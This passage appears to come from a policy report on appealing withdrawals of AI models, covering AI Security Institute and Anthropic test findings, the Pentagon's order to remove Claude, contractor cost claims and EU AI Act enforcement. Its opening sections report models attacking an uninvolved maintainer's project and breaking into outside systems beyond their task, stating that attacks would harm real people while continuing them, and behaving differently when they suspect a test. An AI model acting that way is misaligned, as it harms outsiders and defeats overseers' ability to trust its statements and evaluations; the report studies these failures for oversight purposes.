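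Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Stronger signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to write that the system might be real, but had no clear effect on what it did. A reminder of which systems it could use stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise after the target became unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from quitting. It tried seven more times to quit during the session. Much of the blame for what it did next belongs to the software, but the model still broke into an outsider's system without questioning whether it had permission.

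Comparing versions under the same conditions is the best way to show that a fault belongs to one of them. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while seven other Claude models did so in 12% to 39%. That gap is far too large to be luck, so it is good evidence about Mythos 5 in particular. The rates for Opus 5 (31%) and Mythos 5.1 (33%) differ by only about three runs, which is too few to show which is safer.

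### The UK institute replays its own incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 tried to compromise a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and Cyber Daily reports that it had also mistakenly set them a task with no apparent solution.

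In its *Incident Report*, AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%) across several models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, a rate of 21% with a 95% range of about 10% to 36%. The other models had one such run in 79.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI then investigated how much Mythos 5's behavior depended on what it knew. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for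 up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it continued the attack in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 31%). The instruction clearly helped, but 25 replays are too few to tell how reliable it was.

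Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior. This is still a strong reason not to accept a model's assurances as evidence of how it will act. Officials who question a model about its own case should also test its behavior in the same situation.

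In a replay that starts in the middle of a task, the model continues from a record of its own earlier misconduct. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that a model tends to continue what it has started. AISI's result is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 was hard to stop, but weaker evidence of how often it would start such an attack. To study that, the researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them from the beginning.

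### When a model notices the test

Newer Anthropic models did better in AISI's replays, and Opus 5.5 never attacked. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that these newer models also wrote more often that someone might be testing their alignment (whether they behave as people intend). A model that notices such a test generally doesn't attack, so the researchers think this may explain part of the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

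XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Anthropic has some evidence for training. A copy of the final Mythos 5 that had received more training in accepting limits averaged about 2.8 out of 10 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final model. This shows that training can help, but it doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 passed a different organization's test, and both explanations could be partly right.

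Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In every run of Anthropic's simulated exercise where a model did something severely harmful, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. It may have treated the exercise as a game in which nobody could get hurt. Officials therefore can't correct for test awareness just by assuming that models behave worse in real use than in tests.

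AISI's researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model correctly wrote that it was in a simulation. A vendor can argue that the model would have behaved better with real people, and Anthropic considers such conduct less worrying when the scenario was recognizably a test. The researchers have the better argument about Mythos 5, because it also called its surroundings simulated when they were real. A vendor could still rebut the evidence by showing that its model reliably distinguishes simulations from real settings.

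Clean results should be discounted more heavily when the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 300 runs but remarks in 240 of them that it is probably in a test. If those 240 runs are no evidence of how it behaves in real use, the agency can count only the other 60, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 5% instead of 1%. At 100,000 actions a day, that raises the limit from 1,000 failures a day to 5,000. Even counting all 60 may be too generous, because a model can recognize a test without saying so.

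Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognize by copying real cases, including the usual files, typing errors and interruptions. They can also watch a new version at work with limited permissions, which tests it under real conditions but exposes people to its mistakes. Either way, the report should state how often the model mentioned being tested and give separate results for those runs.

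### The vendor's word and the outside reviewer

Some facts about a model are available only from its vendor. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company is now reasonably confident that leaving out those tasks was a mistake. The admission is believable partly because it is embarrassing. An outsider could hardly have discovered the choice by testing the released model.

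But a vendor's statement can be true and still give the wrong impression. Since May 2025, Anthropic had deployed models with filters to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms. A vendor that declares a safeguard "in place" should therefore specify which model versions, dates and access routes it covers.

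Comparing a vendor's conclusions with its own figures also helps. Anthropic wrote in September that Mythos 5 had performed worse than all its other production models in every simulated replication. But in one set of tests, Anthropic's chart shows Sonnet 4.6 trying to get out of a restricted environment in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. In another, none of the production models, Mythos 5 included, carried out the attack. The mistake doesn't change the overall picture of Mythos 5, but readers could find it only because Anthropic published the figures.

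METR's work shows how much outside reviewers depend on material that the public can't see. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring and no way to know it.

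The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. METR had more access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended on what was missing. METR agreed that the risk from automated R&D had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

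*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not an effective check, citing social ties between the two organizations' staff and Anthropic's power to withdraw METR's access. METR has disagreed with Anthropic publicly, however. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. The objection about access is stronger than the one about social ties. A reviewer whom the vendor can dismiss may produce useful evidence, but an official deciding whether to revoke a model's access also needs a way to get evidence that the vendor would rather withhold.

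### Making the evidence contestable

Evidence is contestable if the other side has a practical way to find mistakes in it. That requires preserved logs, access to the exact model version, a test that others can repeat, and published error rates.

Logs need protection first because routine deletion can destroy them within weeks. On the day an agency suspends a model, it should tell the vendor and deployer to keep everything the model read and did, and its settings and instructions. The agency should keep its own records too, especially on classified systems whose prompts the vendor can't see. Sensitive logs can be shared. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts of the July incident, while a larger group used redacted copies. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own tests.

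A vendor that replaces a suspended version should keep a working copy of it until the case ends, so that the other side can test it. An ordinary customer account may not give enough access for this. AISI's researchers could read the models' full reasoning and turn off the cybersecurity filters, which most deployers can't do.

A repeatable test should produce a similar failure rate each time, even though the model's exact words will vary. Suppose an agency finds 12 failures in 200 runs and the vendor, using what it believes is the same test, finds 2 in 200. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur about once in a hundred such comparisons. The two sides probably used different settings or counted failures differently, and they should compare those details before either accuses the other of dishonesty. Nobody can make this comparison for the Pentagon's memorandum on Claude,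 because it relied on contract terms and press statements instead of test results.

Error rates matter most when software determines what counts as a failure. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are faulty. It catches 90 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 good actions, or 999. Only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are real faults, even though it classifies about 99% of actions correctly. A failed automated check, of the kind the GSA's contract clause allows, therefore justifies reading the log but is often weak evidence of a fault. Someone should examine a random sample of the flagged actions by hand and give the vendor the results, including the actions that turned out to be harmless.

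## Should the vendor, the deployer or both be able to appeal, and to whom?

When an official withdraws a model's operating authority, both the vendor and the deployer lose something, and each holds part of the evidence. Either company can check the evidence against the model only if it has a right to challenge the decision.

| | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What it loses | Sales, and its reputation with other customers | A working tool, and the cost of replacing it |
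| What it knows best | Training, safeguards and failures elsewhere | Settings, instructions, permissions and logs |
| What it may not see | Prompts and results on the deployer's systems | How the vendor trained a version, or what an update changed |
| Where it would rather the fault lay | In the deployer's settings | In the model |
| When it may not bother to appeal | The customer is small | Another model works as well |

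The vendor usually has more money at stake. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse. A subcontractor with 30 employees may lose far less but be in greater danger of closing.

### When each blames the other

Suppose a city uses a model to sort building permit applications. After an update, the model approves 60 restaurant kitchens without sending them to the fire inspector, and the state fire marshal orders the city to turn it off. The vendor points out that the city's instructions said to approve any complete application. The city replies that the same instructions worked for a year, until the vendor changed the model.

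Both statements can be true. If only the vendor appeals, the reviewer may never learn that the old version handled kitchens correctly, and if only the city appeals, the reviewer may not hear that the vendor had warned customers to rewrite their instructions. The finding also matters outside the case, because the vendor could lose its contracts with other cities if the model was at fault, and the city could lose its claim for a refund if the instructions were.

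The vendor and the deployer may also agree too easily. The vendor could offer a city a free year of service if it accepts the blame, which would end their dispute but leave other cities that use the model with the same faulty update. So the reviewer should be able to test the model even after the parties settle.

Either the vendor or the deployer should be able to appeal alone, but the other should be notified and allowed to join. A finding of fault shouldn't bind a company that had no chance to contest it. What each may contest should depend on the measure. If one system loses one permission, the deployer is the natural party to challenge it. If the government excludes a vendor altogether, the vendor should contest the grounds, and deployers should have a say on how much time they need and whether their own use is safe enough to continue.

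Under *O'Bannon*, the nursing home case, people whom a government action hurts only indirectly have no constitutional right to a hearing. An agency can still hear deployers. The main argument against doing so is that one exclusion can affect thousands of them, but the agency can take written comments from them as a group and rule individually only on requests for exemptions.

### Contractors told to remove Claude

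On March 6, 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that contractors had the same deadline to stop using them on Pentagon work. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify that they had complied, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

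Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative". The part of the military that wanted the exemption had to submit a plan for managing the risk. A contractor that thought its use harmless therefore had to persuade its customer to apply. Under the general purchasing rules on exclusion orders, agencies also seek the waivers, including temporary ones, as SamSearch's *FAR 4.2305* explains.

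Contractors had less time to comply as the order passed down the hierarchy. Davies issued a second memo on April 2, the day Judge Lin's temporary injunction took effect. It was nearly identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk, and it moved the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force issued its own order on May 21. On July 9, its research laboratory told contractors to report all their uses of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove the products by September 1. A contractor that first learned of the order on July 9 had 54 days rather than the full 180, though some had earlier notice.

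Contractors also struggled to find out what the government had banned. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that the § 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general license to write software for a military system. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) adds that the lawyers left the Pentagon free to forbid that military use in some other way. But the Air Force laboratory wanted to know about any use of Claude anywhere in a contractor's systems.

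Law firms read the reporting duties differently too. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) described a contract clause that requires a report within three business days and a remediation plan within ten. But that clause concerns formal exclusion orders, and Wiley noted that the government had not issued one against Anthropic. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Deployers have good reason to follow the broadest reading of an order if they can't get a ruling on what it covers.

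Accounts of the disruption differ. TechNet and three other trade groups told the California court in a June brief that some of their members would need at least six months to replace Claude and that many had found no substitute for some tasks (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). In October, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026).

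The trade groups and Palantir each had a reason to slant their accounts. The trade groups, which named no companies, wanted the court to end the designation, and Palantir had a large customer to reassure. The BBC's reporting falls between the two accounts. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays the BBC's report that the Pentagon did stop using Claude, but later than planned because so many systems contained it. The Pentagon's experience is weak evidence of how the switch goes for small subcontractors, which can't assign a team of engineers to it.

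No contractor appears to have had a hearing before it had to remove Claude, and contractors spoke in the litigation mainly through their trade groups' briefs. 41 U.S.C. § 1327 allows challenges to a § 4713 exclusion, or to an agency's steps to carry it out, only through a petition to the D.C. Circuit or a contract claim. The petition is open to a party that the government has notified of the exclusion, which in practice means the vendor. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to rehear Anthropic's case, writing that "no other court can revisit" the September decision (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

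### Who pays for the switch?

That leaves deployers with a claim for money. If the government changes how a contractor must do its work, even informally, the contractor can ask for a higher price on the theory of "constructive change". The law firm McCarter & English thinks contractors have a strong fairness argument, because the government had put Claude on its approved vendor list and urged companies to adopt commercial AI. But the firm's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* warns that a contractor needs a written direction from its contracting officer and must tie each cost to a particular contract. The contractor should also record costs as they arise, because companies that reconstructed their costs later, after an earlier ban on Huawei equipment, mostly recovered nothing.

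The claim goes first to the contracting officer, who has 60 days to decide it or, if it is large, to say when a decision will come. The contractor can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Both tribunals are independent and can award money, but neither can reinstate the model. A subcontractor has no contract with the government, so it needs the main contractor to bring its claim.

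In its defense, the government could argue that removing Claude was part of the original bargain, because many military technology contracts already require the contractor to "mitigate supply chain risk". It could also invoke the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government doesn't pay its contractors for the effects of public and general measures. A contractor could answer that an order against one named vendor isn't a general measure.

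McCarter & English expected contractors' claims to become stronger if a court found the designation unlawful. Judge Lin found the § 3252 designation unlawful, but the Pentagon can argue that contractors would have had to remove Claude under § 4713 anyway. Civilian agencies are more exposed to such claims. Lawfare argued in the spring that contractors could separately challenge any termination that rested only on the president's social media post.

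Deployers will have to consider this risk when choosing a vendor. The D.C. Circuit's definition covers vendors that openly enforce limits on use, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that it creates uncertainty for every commercial technology firm in defense work. CCIA is one of the groups behind the June brief, but its concern follows directly from the majority's reasoning.

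### Losing an authorization to operate

Most withdrawals will be less drastic than an exclusion. When an agency's authorizing official rescinds an authorization to operate, the vendor has no appeal under federal security guidance, but it can send the official new facts or complain to the agency's head. If the contract made the authorization a condition of payment, the vendor may receive no further payment. If it didn't, the agency may have to end the contract for its own convenience and pay for the work done so far.

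One reason to leave the official in charge is that federal law makes the agency responsible for the security of its systems, while an outside reviewer who ordered the official to accept a risk would not have to answer for any resulting breach. It would make more sense for the reviewer to correct factual errors, for instance by finding that the model did not leak the files, and send the decision back to the official.

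FedRAMP, part of the GSA, assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Its older monitoring guide had four steps: a detailed review of the problem, a corrective action plan, suspension and revocation. If FedRAMP withdraws a certification, agencies can no longer presume that the security assessment is adequate, and each authorizing official has to decide whether to keep the service.

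The 2022 FedRAMP statute gives vendors no appeal. However, federal law defines a "license" to include an agency's certificate or approval, so a vendor could argue that § 558(c) entitles it to written notice and a chance to fix the problem. FedRAMP gave both to the ten services that ignored its emails in July. A vendor that wanted more than that would have to sue.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, also requires agencies to safely stop using a "high-impact" AI system if it doesn't meet minimum practices and they can't properly reduce the risk. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum excludes national security systems. It gave agencies a year to put the minimum practices in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human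 oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work.

Under the same memorandum, a person harmed by an AI-assisted decision should, where appropriate, get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The vendor and any contractor that runs the system get neither when the agency shuts it off. The budget office may have assumed that the agency is always the deployer and doesn't need protection from itself. The agency often is the deployer, but a contractor that runs a benefits system may disagree with the agency about why the system failed.

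### When the vendor cuts off the customer

A private vendor can also suspend a deployer, whose protection then depends mostly on the contract. The standard terms favor the vendor.

Under Google Cloud's 2025 terms, a customer that breaks the acceptable use policy gets a warning and must correct the violation "within 24 hours of Google's request". Google can suspend the customer's use without a warning if, for example, it reasonably believes the use could harm the service or other customers, or that the law requires immediate action. It will give the basis for such a suspension "as soon as is reasonably possible", but only if the customer asks. Amazon Web Services, which resells models from several vendors, can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it determines the customer's use poses a security risk.

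Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 let it suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its use restrictions. Anthropic promises "reasonable efforts to provide written notice" and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It must give 30 days' notice to end the contract without a reason. None of the three contracts lets a business customer appeal a suspension to someone outside the company, except through the ordinary routes for legal disputes.

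In June 2025 the coding-software company Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models with less than five days' notice, according to its chief executive, Varun Mohan. Anthropic's rival OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. The reason was apparently commercial, so Windsurf would have had no safety or misconduct finding to appeal, and a longer notice period would have helped it more.

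Vendors have a fair argument for moving quickly, because an attacker could keep using a customer's stolen key while the dispute is settled. That justifies suspending access immediately, but not withholding the reason. A 2019 EU regulation went further for online marketplaces, requiring them to give business users reasons for a suspension, 30 days' notice of most terminations and an internal complaints process. A large deployer can negotiate similar terms with its AI vendor, but a small one usually has to accept the standard contract and should keep a second model ready.

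### Who should hear the appeal?

The reviewer should at least not be the official who made the decision or anyone who negotiated the contract. In the Claude case, Anthropic had to ask Hegseth to reverse his own decision. A senior official elsewhere in the same agency is the easiest reviewer to arrange and may be enough for a lost permission, but is less suitable for a revocation or exclusion because that official still has the same boss. DOHA's judges have a similar problem, though the rules at least require them to be impartial.

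A company that loses a bid gets better treatment than an excluded one. The losing bidder can protest to the GAO, which is outside the executive branch. A prompt protest usually pauses the new contract, and the company's outside lawyers can read the winning bid under an order that forbids them to share it with their client. The GAO has 100 days to rule. It only makes recommendations, but agencies nearly always follow them. Section 1327 bars such protests against supply-chain exclusions.

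A reviewer's technical competence matters more for models than for clearances, because the reviewer can rerun the test that the agency relied on. Judges at the US patent office must have both "competent legal knowledge and scientific ability", and they hear cases in panels of at least three. An AI panel could have one lawyer and two people who know how to evaluate models.

Those two people would be hard to find because many of the best-qualified candidates work for the vendor, its competitors or evaluators that depend on vendors for access. Excluding everyone with a past connection might leave nobody, so the rule should exclude anyone with a current financial interest and require panelists to disclose their other connections.

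A technical panel may also lack the power to decide. In 1980 a board of three scientists advised the Food and Drug Administration not to approve the sweetener aspartame until there was more research on brain tumors. The agency's commissioner approved it the next year. The company and its critics had spent months arguing before a board that could only give advice. A panel's findings on facts, such as how often a model leaks data, should bind the agency unless the agency shows a clear mistake, but the agency should decide how much leakage is acceptable.

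### What the reviewer should see and be able to order

The vendor and the deployer both need the record that the agency relied on before they respond. Assembling it shouldn't take long. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record on Anthropic "slim", yet the company waited 15 days after the notice for the supporting material. The vendor and deployer also have information to keep from each other, such as training methods and customers' files. Lawyers and outside experts can examine it under a protective order like those the GAO uses.

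While an appeal is pending, the reviewer should have options between a full shutdown and full access, such as keeping a tested version running without updates, or letting existing users continue while barring new ones. The reviewer should weigh deployers' losses when choosing among them. When the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the exclusion in April, it weighed Anthropic's losses against the military's needs, MeriTalk reported. That comparison left out the contractors that were rebuilding their products.

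The final remedy should depend on the mistake. If the agency skipped a step, it can repeat the decision properly, although this may change little if the same official still wants the same result. If the evidence was wrong, the reviewer should restore access and require the agency to correct any public accusation. If the fault lay in one deployer's settings, the vendor should get a written finding that it can show to other customers.

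A vendor that wins its case may recover nothing for a year of lost business, because the main US statute for challenging agency decisions doesn't allow money damages. But compensating vendors for all their lost profits would be risky, because an official might leave a dangerous model running to avoid a billion-dollar bill. A reasonable compromise is to repay deployers' documented switching costs when an agency broke its own rules. Those costs are easier to measure than lost profits, and deployers often did nothing to cause the dispute.

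### Evidence that the companies can't see

Some appeals will depend on classified evidence, such as an intelligence report that a foreign service has found a way to control the model. The easiest way to protect the appellant is to provide an unclassified summary, which the vendor's own engineers can respond to. But the agency writes the summary and may leave out whatever helps the appeal. The summary may also be too vague to give engineers much to test, for example if it says only that "the model responds to a hidden trigger."

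A security-cleared lawyer can read the original evidence. *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012) concerned an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the Treasury should have pursued measures such as a summary or access for a cleared lawyer, though it found the error harmless. However, a cleared lawyer usually can't discuss the evidence with the client and may not understand a claim about model weights. A vendor should be able to send a cleared technical expert too. The government also controls who has a clearance, and Mark Zaid's case shows that it may revoke the clearance of a lawyer it dislikes.

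Britain uses special advocates, whom the government's law officers appoint from a list of security-cleared barristers. A special advocate represents the interests of a person excluded from closed hearings but isn't that person's lawyer. After seeing the secret evidence, the advocate generally can't speak to the person without permission. British judges ruled in 2009 that people under strict terrorism controls must be told enough of the case against them to give their advocate useful instructions.

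Companies have used this system. In 2009 the British Treasury barred the country's financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over alleged links to Iran's nuclear program. The Supreme Court held a closed hearing in 2013, then found that the secret material made no difference to its decision. It ruled for the bank, partly because the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond before the ban. Governments can overestimate how much a case depends on secrets, so a reviewer should first ask whether the open evidence is enough.

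For AI models, the best arrangement is probably to give everyone a summary of the evidence and let a cleared expert run tests on the original. A special advocate would help when the vendor has no cleared staff or the government won't clear the vendor's lawyer. Anthropic would seldom have needed one, since it held a Top Secret facility clearance and the Pentagon's case against it was public.

### Would appeals slow urgent protection?

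Security officials can object that with every appeal, the staff who understand the fault would spend days preparing files instead of dealing with the danger. A vendor with many lawyers could appeal every restriction to wear the agency down, and letting both the vendor and the deployer appeal could double the work. Officials who expect an appeal may also wait for perfect evidence before they act, while the model keeps running.

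An appeal doesn't have to delay protection, however, because the stop order can stay in force until a reviewer lifts it. A weak appeal then creates work for the agency but leaves the model off. The reviewer can hear both companies in one case and reject repeated appeals that offer nothing new. Officials who hesitate to suspend a model are a more serious problem. A low standard of proof for short suspensions helps, as does protecting officials who act in good faith from personal liability.

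A reviewer will sometimes restore a model that really is unsafe, which is a good reason to restore access in stages when the possible harm is severe. But this risk is a weak argument against allowing appeals when removal is slow. The Pentagon called Claude a risk on February 27 and gave itself until September 29 to remove it. A contractor could have had a month to explain its use of Claude, and the Pentagon a month to reply, without changing that deadline.

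## What appeal routes do the EU AI Act and US frontier AI laws and bills provide?

The EU AI Act lets a regulator take an AI model off the market, and it gives the vendor a right to reply and a way to reach a court. The United States has no such law. Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would create this power, and Anthropic has circulated a fourth. Three states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, that rely on disclosure and fines. Only California's is in force so far.

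### How the EU can withdraw a model

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built with them. The European Commission, through its AI Office, is the sole enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems (Orrick, 2024). The Act doesn't cover AI used only for defense or national security, so it would not have applied to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

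A case under the EU AI Act usually starts when the European Commission uses its power under *Article 91* to demand documents and information from the model's provider. The Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, and it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A firm that has built a product on the model can also prompt a case by filing a reasoned complaint.

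Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if the answers don't settle whether the vendor has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

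Evaluators can get far more access under these rules than outside reviewers usually have. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the vendor's employees have. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any vendor over at least the past 12 months, and the vendor may object to the experts. The Commission can also make the vendor switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators tried. This keeps the vendor from learning the test, but the vendor then can't check a result unless the Commission shares its records.

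The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measures the Commission may request after the evaluation: steps to comply with the Act, steps to reduce a systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Oddly, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it requests steps to reduce a risk, but a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". EU law's general requirement of proportionality should keep officials from exploiting that gap, because they would have to explain why a milder measure wasn't enough.

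The word "request" is also misleading, since a vendor that refuses risks a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### What the vendor can say in reply

Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives vendors of general-purpose models the rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's law on enforcing product rules. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, describes this as a safeguard where the Act's own procedural rights are insufficient. Under Article 18, officials must give a company at least 10 working days to respond before they take a measure against it. They must state the exact grounds for the measure and tell the company how and by when it can challenge it. In an urgent case they can act first, but they must then hear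 the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This written rule resembles the compromise that American courts reach case by case.

Before fining a vendor, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The draft rules had allowed 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The vendor receives the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read other documents in the file without redactions if they agree not to share them with the vendor.

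The 21-day period and the access to the file apply only to fines. If the Commission asks a vendor to withdraw a model, the vendor gets Article 18's shorter period and has no express right to see the file, although losing the European market could cost it much more than 3% of turnover. US export control law has the same imbalance.

The most disputed provision lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the vendor broke the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight, and its order can keep a model off the market. The tech trade group CCIA Europe objected to the draft rule in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation* (2026), arguing that the Act allows such orders only against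 AI systems, that the Commission can't give itself new powers through procedural rules, and that the draft gave vendors no right to be heard.

The Commission kept the provision. CCIA's complaint about hearings is weaker than its complaint about the Commission's power, because Article 94 of the Act still applies and requires at least a prompt hearing afterward. The Commission adopted the rules under articles that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, but an order to block a model is neither an evaluation nor a fine. The Act's list of conduct that can bring a fine also doesn't include disobeying an interim order, which suggests that its drafters had no such order in mind. The rule sets no end date for interim orders, whereas the EU's laws on competition and online platforms both require them to run for a specified period.

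### Going to court in Luxembourg

A vendor has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. If the decision imposes a fine, the judges may cancel, reduce or increase it. They can review only acts with binding legal effects, so the Commission might argue that a "request" to withdraw a model doesn't qualify. The vendor has a good counterargument, because it can be fined for refusing, but no court appears to have decided the point.

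The Commission's decision stays in force during the case, which usually takes well over a year. The vendor can ask the court's president to suspend the decision, but must show an arguable case and serious, irreparable harm. EU judges seldom count lost money as irreparable unless the loss might put the company out of business. A large vendor would therefore probably have to keep its model off the market until the judgment.

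Deployers would find it harder to challenge a decision. Anyone the decision isn't addressed to must generally show that it concerns them directly and individually, and the Court of Justice has read "individually" narrowly since *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963). A hospital that is one of thousands of customers using a withdrawn model would probably fail that test.

### The first investigations

The Commission may soon use these powers against Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the AI Office's inquiry into the break-ins during testing that Anthropic disclosed in July, and a similar one in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

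*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Officials wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organization based in the EU. Opening proceedings would start the procedure that can lead to a fine. It would not take either company's models off the market, but the Commission can request a withdrawal whether or not it opens proceedings.

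It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already questioning the Act's reach in October. The exclusion doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and Anthropic had meant its models to stay inside one.

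The Commission's best reply relies on the vendor's other duties under Article 55, which requires a company with highly capable models on the market to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the violation would be poor containment across the company's testing, and officials wouldn't have to show that any single test was unlawful.

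That theory is plausible for a model that was already on sale when the test took place. It is much harder to apply to an unreleased version, such as the early copy of Opus 4.6 in one of Anthropic's incidents, because the exclusion seems to describe exactly that situation. The Commission should therefore establish each version's release date before relying on the incident.

### When the risk comes from an AI system

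National authorities use a different procedure, in Articles 79 to 81, for AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose that a recruitment firm in Lyon ranks applicants with software subject to the Act, and the French authority suspects that the software marks down people over 50. The case could go like this:

1. The authority evaluates the software. If it breaks the Act, the authority orders the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Article 18's right to a prior hearing applies.
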